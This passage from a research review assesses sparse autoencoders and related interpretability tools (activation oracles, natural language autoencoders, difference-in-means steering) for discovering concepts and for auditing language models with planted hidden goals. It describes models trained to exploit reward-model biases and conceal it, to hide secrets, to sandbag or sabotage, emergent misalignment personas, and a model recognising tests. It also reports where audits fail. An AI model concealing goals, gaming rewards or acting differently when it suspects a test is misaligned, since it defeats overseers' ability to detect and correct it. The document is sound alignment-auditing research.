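Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEs as a general tool for analysing text. The team's earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compares latents to tags that record each text's properties. A researcher can use the latents to find how two collections differ, which properties occur together, how texts group along a chosen theme, or which texts have a given property. Nanda and Lewis Smith supervised the project. Both had worked on the DeepMind post that announced the retreat from SAEs.

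Jiang and colleagues report that the tags revealed larger differences between collections than language models did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost, and identified biases more reliably. The tags were also better than ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts by a property. The cost savings are mostly smaller than those of HypotheSAEs on the speeches, which cost about a ninth as much as direct prompting and a fifty-fourth as much as NLParam. Cheaper language models could plausibly cancel a twofold saving.

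In one example, the researchers compared the outputs of AI models and found that Grok 4 takes more care than other frontier models to state its assumptions and consider different readings of a question. In another, they looked for trigger phrases that the open model Tulu 3 had picked up from its training data. Such phrases are unanticipated instances of a known concept, but Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe could not have revealed them in advance.

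### Rediscovering classes withheld from training

Images allow a stricter test because people have already labelled many photographs region by region. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE without labels on the activations that DINOv3, a vision model, produced for ImageNet images. They then used a different dataset, ADE20K, in which annotators had outlined objects such as people and toilets, and checked which of its classes had a matching latent.

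DINOv3 divides an image into small patches. For each class, the team found the feature whose activity best predicted which patches belonged to that class. Average precision measures how well a feature ranks the patches of its class above all others, with 1 as a perfect score. The team counted a class as covered if its best feature scored at least 0.3.

The other methods were k-means, which sorts patches into clusters; principal component analysis; and SemiNMF, a form of matrix factorisation that builds each activation from non-negative amounts of learned parts. Purity is the share of a feature's 16 highest-scoring patches that belong to the matching class.

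| Method | Mean average precision | Classes covered | Purity of the top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

The SAE covered more than three times as many classes as the next-best methods. The number of candidates alone doesn't explain this, because k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had latents (16,384). The SAE still missed almost three-quarters of the classes at a fairly lenient threshold. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the earliest latents capture the most general features, raised coverage to about 40%.

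Naming features from their strongest examples can be misleading, as the purity column shows. k-means had the highest purity but by far the lowest coverage. Its top patches looked consistent even though its clusters tracked hardly any class as a whole. The living-room latent had the same kind of fault, because it ignored living rooms described in French.

Another limitation is that Beattie and colleagues used the withheld labels to pick the best feature for each class, so the scores measure how often a dictionary contains a concept, not how often a researcher without labels would notice it. Their experiment with *Heliconius* butterflies is closer to a real search. They scored each latent by how well its activity separated two similar-looking subspecies, using 2·|AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation. The team supplied only the names of the subspecies, but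 latents for the markings that biologists use to tell the subspecies apart consistently ranked near the top. The team says that finding markings unknown to science remains future work.

### Checking a concept without the SAE

An SAE that misses most classes could still be useful for discovery because, as Peng and colleagues argue in a position paper, researchers can test a suggested concept without using the latent that suggested it. The same five researchers also wrote HypotheSAEs, whose held-out test works this way.

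Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 headlines express surprise, and that a latent is active on 300 headlines, 270 of which express surprise. The latent misses 730 cases as a detector, but for discovery it only has to make the researcher think of surprise. The researcher can then label all 10,000 headlines for surprise directly and compare clicks on the 1,000 with clicks on the other 9,000, so the latent's misses don't affect the comparison.

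This check removes many bad candidates. Across the three datasets, a quarter of the HypotheSAEs descriptions failed on held-out data. In the larger run on the speeches, two-thirds of the 100 descriptions failed, though some of these probably failed because they overlapped with others. But the check cannot restore what the SAE left out. If all 270 headlines were about shocked celebrities, and only this kind of surprise attracted readers, marking every headline that expressed surprise would dilute the effect, and the researcher might abandon a real finding because its description was too broad. If no latent captures a concept, there is no description of it to check.

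Testing many latents produces false leads, just as a long list of labelled vectors does. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a paper aimed at economists, therefore pairs a large set of SAE concepts with statistical tests designed for large sets. The SAE is trained on an outside corpus, so the test sample doesn't affect which concepts are available. Independent testing also helps when latents vary between training runs, to the extent that a concept that passes no longer depends on the run that suggested it.

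### Supervision by outcomes

The butterfly search requires the names of the subspecies, and HypotheSAEs requires a record of clicks. In both cases the researchers provide the outcomes but do not specify in advance which concept to look for.

Researchers can also compute a direction directly from outcome labels, as in a difference in means. NLParam is similar in that it uses the outcome to learn its units and generates descriptions of them afterwards. It found about half as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs, which learns its latents first and uses the outcome only to choose among them. The methods also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the earlier observation that directions found with labels can be hard to interpret.

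Some searches don't need outcome data that is hard to collect. When researchers compare two models, the label is which model wrote each text. The preference study's first two steps use no votes, and they still produce a list of ways responses differ. A person can read the whole list if there are 32 latents, but if there are millions, they need a reason to look at some before others.

### From texts and images to a model's goals

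A developer searching for a hidden goal may have no measured outcome to use in selecting concepts. Upworthy had measured clicks on thousands of headlines, but a model that has not yet acted on its goal provides no examples of misbehaviour to compare with good behaviour. If the model has misbehaved a few times, the developer can use those incidents, but they provide little evidence for selecting concepts.

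A goal is also harder to check for independently than surprise in a headline. A person or a language model can label surprise by reading the headline, without knowing anything about the SAE. But a goal may show only in how a model chooses between actions, so to confirm it, researchers would have to change the activations and observe what the model does, or design new situations in which the goal would make a difference.

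How often a concept appears in the data also matters. The five hidden Wikipedia topics were the most common in the collection, with about 350 articles each. A goal that affects one conversation in a million would give an SAE far fewer examples to learn from.

These results apply best to a model's training text and the text it writes. A model can learn unsafe behaviour from an unsafe preference in its training data, and a developer who finds that preference can correct the data before training. But a strong language model should also be hardest to beat at this kind of analysis, because the evidence is in the text itself. None of these comparisons tests whether SAEs can find a concept that is active inside a model but leaves no recognisable trace in its output, which is where the argument from labels gives them their clearest advantage.

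## Blind audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know the goal, and count how often the auditors find it with each set of tools. The researchers know the goal, so they can check the auditors' answers, which nobody can do when a model has developed its own goals.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the goal of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. Reward models predict what people will prefer, and developers use them to train assistants, so a model with this goal exploits the errors in its own training.

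Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later audited the same model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and they describe how training planted the goal. The model was first trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a harmful aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who talks to the model may therefore notice many oddities, but has to work out the single motive behind them.

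Four human teams audited the model without knowing its goal, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which summarises the later audit, reports that interpretability tools helped auditors succeed by letting them trace the model's odd behaviour back to the training documents that had caused it.

A follow-up experiment in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with language-model agents, so the game could be repeated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked the Oxford documents. They worry that the SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search the data. They also worry that an SAE will miss a concept that is rare in its training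 text, or one that a model pieces together from many documents.

### Searching the data directly

Semantic search retrieves the texts closest in meaning to a query and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Marks later listed it among the simple methods that turned out to work well, calling it "a good baseline in our auditing game".

He distinguished two conclusions that could be drawn from such a result: that SAEs in particular deserve less credit, and that interpretability as a whole is needed less often than researchers had thought. He took the semantic-search result almost entirely as evidence for the second, because it showed that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. But when a linear probe matches an SAE at finding a flaw in a dataset, he thought the credit mostly shifts from SAEs to probes, which are also an interpretability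 method.

In this game, auditors could search the training data without already suspecting the goal, as long as they had noticed a symptom. The invented paper listed the preference for chocolate, so an auditor who had noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe could search for that and find the explanation. However, the researchers had put a plain description of the goal in the training data. Anthropic points out that in practice the responsible data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

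### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with a language-model agent as the auditor. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. In each model, they planted the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods, the harsher of which penalised earlier confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

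The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
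| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering vector | Labelled | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text outside the chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model generates many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once. Scaffolding made a large difference partly because the agent used the plain tools little. It never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

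Four other tools read or changed the model's activations: a second steering vector, an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn intermediate activations into token predictions. Across these four tools, about 38% or 39% of runs succeeded, judging by the averages Sheshadri and colleagues give for different groups of models. This was slightly more than with chat alone. The activation oracle and the steering vector worked best, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

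Black-box tools did best. Both labelled methods were steering vectors, one for honesty and one made from prompts that elicit confessions. There were no probes, and an auditor without a hypothesis would probably have nothing to train one on. The honesty vector did harm because models steered with it often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

The SAE did help in one case, where models were sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With the version trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. The agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with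 scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training against confession. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different laboratories.

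The agent didn't always form the right hypothesis when it had relevant evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

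Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained with documents, but averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained with conversations. On the hardest group, trained with conversations and the harsher method for preventing confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The ranking in the table therefore mostly reflects results on the easier models, and no kind of tool did well on the hardest ones.

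### Knowledge a model won't state

A model can also hide a fact instead of a behaviour. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gives hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo. Another follows encoded instructions in its prompt. The third tailors its advice to a user of one gender but claims not to know the user's gender.

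The auditor was a smaller language model, and it knew what sort of secret to look for. For each conversation it also received the output of one tool. For the SAE, the team ranked latents by

score = (average activity on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / frequency)

where frequency is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active. This favours unusual latents. With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 2.3 for a latent active on one token in ten and about 9.2 for one active on one token in 10,000, so the rarer latent needs only a quarter of the activity to rank equally high.

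On ordinary requests, both the logit lens and the SAE helped the auditor in most settings. The same information from the original model, before it learned a secret, gave almost no help, so the signal came from the secret. Tokens from the logit lens were generally more useful than descriptions of SAE latents, probably because these secrets were specific words or instructions and the descriptions were broad.

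When the prompts asked for the secret outright, black-box methods worked clearly better. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Methods that read activations also helped on these two, but less. Nothing worked well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. This limits every method that reads activations, with or without labels, because the auditor has to examine the model while it is using the secret.

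Black-box methods have not performed best in every such audit. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game with models that deliberately underperform, a behaviour called sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise the result as showing that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### Activation oracles

An SAE leaves the auditor with numbered latents to interpret. Two newer methods produce sentences instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation v. After an early layer, the oracle's own activation h at that position becomes

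h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from different sources all have a consistent size when added.

The roughly one million training examples come from three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle sees activations from a conversation and answers questions about the conversation's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant has. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts the words that came before or after the text that produced the activations, which needs no labels. Adding the third task improved most results even when the team held the number of examples constant.

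An oracle therefore needs labels in training, but not for the concept an auditor later asks about. The team never trained it on activations from a fine-tuned model, yet it could extract secrets from such models. It was right 21% of the time on the secret-word models, against 4% for the best earlier method that used activations, and 59% of the time on the encoded instructions, against 52%. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used activations on all four auditing tasks, and matched or beat the best competing method of any kind on three of them.

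In the secret-keeping tests, the researchers asked directly for the kind of secret they knew was there. In the fourth task, which was more open, they gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and asked it only to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent used the answers to work out the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The agent did about as well with the oracle as with an earlier interpretability method that needed tuning for each task, and slightly better than with black-box methods. An oracle can thus suggest a concept that the question doesn't name, though it learned to do this partly from labelled questions about other concepts.

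*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with the question dataset and the word-prediction task. Its fixes include better conversations, text the model itself wrote, and activations from several layers at once.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same purpose as an SAE, to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a passage of ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation x into an explanation. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce x again. Training makes the average of

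‖x − reconstruction‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

The NLAs ended up explaining 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average activation.

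No stage uses concept labels, but both copies of the model first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the four or five features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The team added this step because the verbaliser produced nonsense when they started with plain copies. They acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. If a concept has no word, an explanation can only describe it in existing words, which Hewitt and colleagues thought possible but cumbersome.

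The team then returned to the 2025 game with a new auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the documents about the Oxford paper. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

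This audit supports the argument from labels better than any of the others. The concept was active inside the model, the model had learned to conceal it, and an unsupervised method found it when the auditors could not search the data. The SAE failed under the same conditions, so the success of one unsupervised method is weak evidence that another will work.

The experiment was easier than a real search in three ways. First, the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the story of the Oxford paper. Developers could do the same with a real model, but explanations from such an NLA may draw on information in the verbaliser's weights as well as in the activation. Starting from an ordinary copy of Haiku would help separate the two.

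The team also used earlier research to help choose the layer. That research had found a representation of reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint. When the team trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, as in its main evaluations, their output mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who used only that depth would probably have missed the root cause.

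Finally, the team extended the earlier experiment's scoring rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. This is reasonable, since the old rules favoured evidence from training data, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. AuditBench did not include NLAs, so there is also no common ranking of NLAs and scaffolded black-box tools.

A success rate of 12% may still be useful because a developer can repeat the audit. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 72% of the time, compared with at most 26% if the success rate were below 3%. But the developer would also have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones.

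When the agents could search the first-stage training text, which contained the Oxford documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The NLA didn't help in this setting. Agents with data from every stage did worse than agents with only the first-stage data, apparently because they assumed the problem must be in the later training and spent their time searching there.

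### When the describing model invents things

A probe or an SAE applies a simple calculation to an activation, but a verbaliser, a language model that describes the activation, can also guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbaliser might infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there.

One test of the explanations checked their claims about the input against the text. A substantial share of these claims were false, but the errors were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but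 the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

The reconstruction objective explains part of the problem. For a given explanation, the reconstructor minimises squared error by returning the average of all activations that the explanation could describe. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) points out that two explanations can therefore earn the same reward even if they describe quite different sets of activations, as long as the sets have the same average. Suppose the activation is a single number, 0. An explanation that means "exactly 0" and one that means "either −1 or 1" both lead to a reconstruction of 0, so training cannot favour the correct one. Chen proposes basing the reward on the whole range of activations an explanation implies, not just their average.

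Findings conflict on whether longer training makes NLAs produce more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in NLAs for Claude models. Chen found that unsupported details increased during standard training on the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could lower scores on some auditing tasks. They also developed extensions that reduce false claims and others that let an NLA use activations from several layers and positions.

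Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text, and they matter more in an audit. One test is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation for one token, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so the explanation had captured something that influenced the model's choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's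 public interface.

Another weakness of activation oracles is that a question can suggest its own answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted statement, for example that a model takes its user to be Russian, is stronger evidence than a "yes" when asked whether it does. This is a practical reason to prefer discovery without labels even when the concept has a familiar name.

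### Traces of narrow training

Planted goals may also be unusually easy to read from activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with false beliefs, secret words or other planted properties. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

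The averages revealed the planted property even though the texts had nothing to do with it. Suppose fine-tuning changes each activation by b + n, where b is the same for every text and n varies between texts with an average of zero. Averaging over 10,000 texts leaves b intact and shrinks n about a hundredfold, if the texts are independent. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average change pointed to cooking words, and adding it to the model's activations during an unrelated request made the model write about cakes.

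An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The calculation is a difference in means, with each activation labeled by the model that produced it, so nobody has to name the concept.

Minder and colleagues attribute the constant b to training examples that all share a subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed b, but sometimes the model then learned the planted property less well. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft. They had trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the secret word. After they added ten times as much unrelated data, no method did well on the secret word.

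This matters for AuditBench too. Methods that use activations had their clearest gains on models trained with documents and the milder training against confession, where they averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These gains may come partly from traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not leave. But such traces also help black-box tools. Text completion probably works so well on models trained with documents because it prompts them to write similar text, and user sampling revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic by reproducing the kind of user in the training conversations.

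### What the designers and auditors already know

These audits test discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, because the auditors cannot specify the answer in advance. But a designer has to think of a goal before planting it, and a grader has to recognise it in an auditor's report, so every planted goal is one that people can put into words. Finding such a goal doesn't show that a method would find one that people could not readily describe. Failure is more informative than success because the planted goals are simple.

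The designers also have to confirm that the planting worked. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in situations designed to bring it out. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it excludes goals that leave no recognisable trace in the output, and unsupervised methods should be most useful for finding those goals. Every model in AuditBench misbehaves visibly if someone asks the right question, so black-box tools were bound to have a chance.

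Auditors in these games know that something is hidden, so they keep looking after an uneventful conversation, and they face no penalty for false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has something hidden, and a run succeeds if one guess in ten is right. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, which makes them easier targets than the models in the other games. Two benign models are also too few to measure false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the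 time.

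## Investigations of models in use

Researchers who examine an ordinary model have no planted answer to check their findings against. Google DeepMind still credits SAEs with unexpected discoveries in such models, including latents that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity, and signs that a model plans ahead. How strongly these cases support the argument from labels depends on what prompted the researchers to investigate, which method suggested the hypothesis, how they confirmed it, and whether labels could also have suggested it.

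### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Language models often make up facts about people or films they don't recognise. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in Google's Gemma 2 models using the public Gemma Scope SAEs. They found one latent that is active on names the model recognises, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another that is active on names it doesn't, such as the invented *20 Angry Men*. Both latents also respond to names of songs, cities and basketball players.

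Google DeepMind, whose researchers supervised the project, says that the team was using SAEs to study hallucination and "stumbled across" these latents. The search in the published paper is more orderly, and it uses labels. The team asked the model for facts about thousands of names from four categories. It labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Each latent then received a score for each category:

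s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

The team ranked latents by their lowest score across the four categories, so that one that worked on athletes but not songs would rank low. It reversed the subtraction to find the latent for unknown names.

Anyone with these labels could have trained a probe instead of using an SAE. Gottesman and Geva, whom Ferrando and colleagues cite, had already trained probes on the activations for names and found that the probes' performance correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about them. Researchers using labels had therefore come close to this discovery without an SAE. The SAE may still have made it easier to notice that one direction could apply to films and songs as well as athletes.

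Steering gave the strongest confirmation. The team asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Strengthening the latent for unknown names made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the latent for known names changed the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a birth date for a fictional player. Google DeepMind points out that the search for the latents did not involve refusals. The effect on refusals was therefore a real test of the hypothesis, because the selection did not guarantee it.

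A smaller result in the same paper is a clearer case of discovery. The team sorted questions by whether a chat model had answered correctly, then looked for latents whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The top latent in one Gemma model was active on news reports in which something is undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It separated right from wrong answers with a modest AUC of 0.73. The labels recorded only correctness, and nobody had supplied the concept of missing information.

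Google DeepMind's planning example came from cross-layer transcoders, another form of dictionary learning. *J-Space* (2026), an article sceptical of claims to read models' minds, lists poetry planning among the things that Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "rabbit" example from that research, the model represents a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends in it.

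A labelled test for such planning is easy to design once the planning has been discovered. A researcher could collect rhyming couplets written by the model, label each with its final word, and train a probe to predict that word from the activations at the end of the first line. The researcher would have to suspect planning, but would not have to guess which word the model had planned. Addition is harder to study this way, because a researcher would have to list possible intermediate results, such as the last digit, the carry or the rough size of the sum, and could detect only what was on the list. The case that an unsupervised method was needed is therefore stronger for addition, where the procedure itself is unknown.

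### Personas behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on bad advice in many fields has the same effect. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

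The OpenAI team wanted to explain a behaviour that was already known. They argued that people would describe the training data ("insecure code") and the result ("generally evil") in different words, so ordinary descriptions must be missing something about what the model learns. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. Then they ran 44 prompts through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased.

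The team kept 1,000 latents with large increases in activity and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. A language-model grader scored the answers for misalignment, and the team selected the ten latents that most strongly produced it. The researchers then interpreted these ten for the first time, using the texts that activated them. One represented what the team called a "toxic persona". It ranked tenth by increase in activity but had the strongest control over misalignment, so steering changed which latent looked most important. Steering against it also suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which the ranking had not tested.

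This procedure is closely related to a difference in means. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of decoder directions plus a constant. Averaging over the prompts after and before fine-tuning, and subtracting, removes the constant:

mean of x after − mean of x before ≈ Δ₁φ₁ + Δ₂φ₂ + Δ₃φ₃ + …

Here Δ is the change in a latent's average activity, and φ is that latent's decoder direction. The left side is a difference in means whose only label is the model version. The SAE splits this vector into parts that researchers can interpret and steer with separately. The right side omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

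*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues used a difference in means directly to find a direction for misalignment. Models that had become misaligned on different datasets gave very similar directions, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Taking the direction from one layer and removing it throughout the network cut one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. So once Betley and colleagues had made the behaviour known, researchers didn't need an SAE to find a direction that controlled it. Nobody can compare that direction numerically with OpenAI's latent, because the two belong to different models.

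The agreement between datasets also has limits. All the models that Soligo and colleagues compared started from the same released model, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes, so some of the similarity may come from their shared origin. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a case in which a direction found in one model did not work as a general "misalignment" vector in another. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it.

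A difference in means gives a direction that can suppress the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The idea of a persona came from the texts that activated the SAE's latents, though a team that had only the transcripts of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini might well have reached the same hypothesis. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a persona familiar from jailbreaks. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this evidence was missing and the SAE helped provide an explanation.

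After the discovery, the SAE's role shifted to searching for known concepts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeats the comparison of latents before and after fine-tuning, but people then choose among the candidates by hand, giving priority to descriptions that involve jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or sarcasm, which are themes from earlier papers. A latent with an unfamiliar description would have a poor chance of selection. OpenAI's latent can also be used for monitoring, as it sometimes indicated that a training procedure was producing misalignment before the team's tests of the model's answers did.

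### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes tests of the model, contains what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. The audit used both labelled and unlabelled methods on the same problem and became the pragmatists' favourite example.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on one set of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it said in over 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic says it made evaluation awareness the main subject of its audit because the model had mentioned tests in its written output more and more often as training went on, and because an SAE comparison showed related latents becoming more active.

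For the SAE comparison, the team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model, then measured which latents became more active between an early version and the final one. On the scenarios that tested for misconduct, several of the largest increases were in latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and a combined category of AI safety and the Rationalist movement, an online community that often discusses AI safety.

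On the 100 tempting scenarios, the team measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model reading its own remark that it was in a test. The increase suggested that the model was representing the scenarios as artificial before it had written anything, which the transcripts could not show.

The ranking alone did not single out evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists the ten largest increases for each of four sets of misconduct scenarios, and the four latents of interest account for 10 of those 40 places. Many of the others concern formatting, including colons in data files and the syntax of programming languages. A latent for sexual roleplay ranked first on scenarios about financial crime, and the card does not explain why. People had also rewritten the automatic labels of all four latents of interest. A team that had not already noticed the model talking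 about tests might have found the same latents less striking.

Next, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might carry evaluation awareness and steered against each in turn. Four were the latents from the comparison, and six were other latents, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The team found these six partly by looking for latents that pointed in a similar direction to labelled vectors. The remaining four were the labelled vectors themselves, each calculated as the difference between the final-token activations for two contrasting prompts, such as a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario.

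| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
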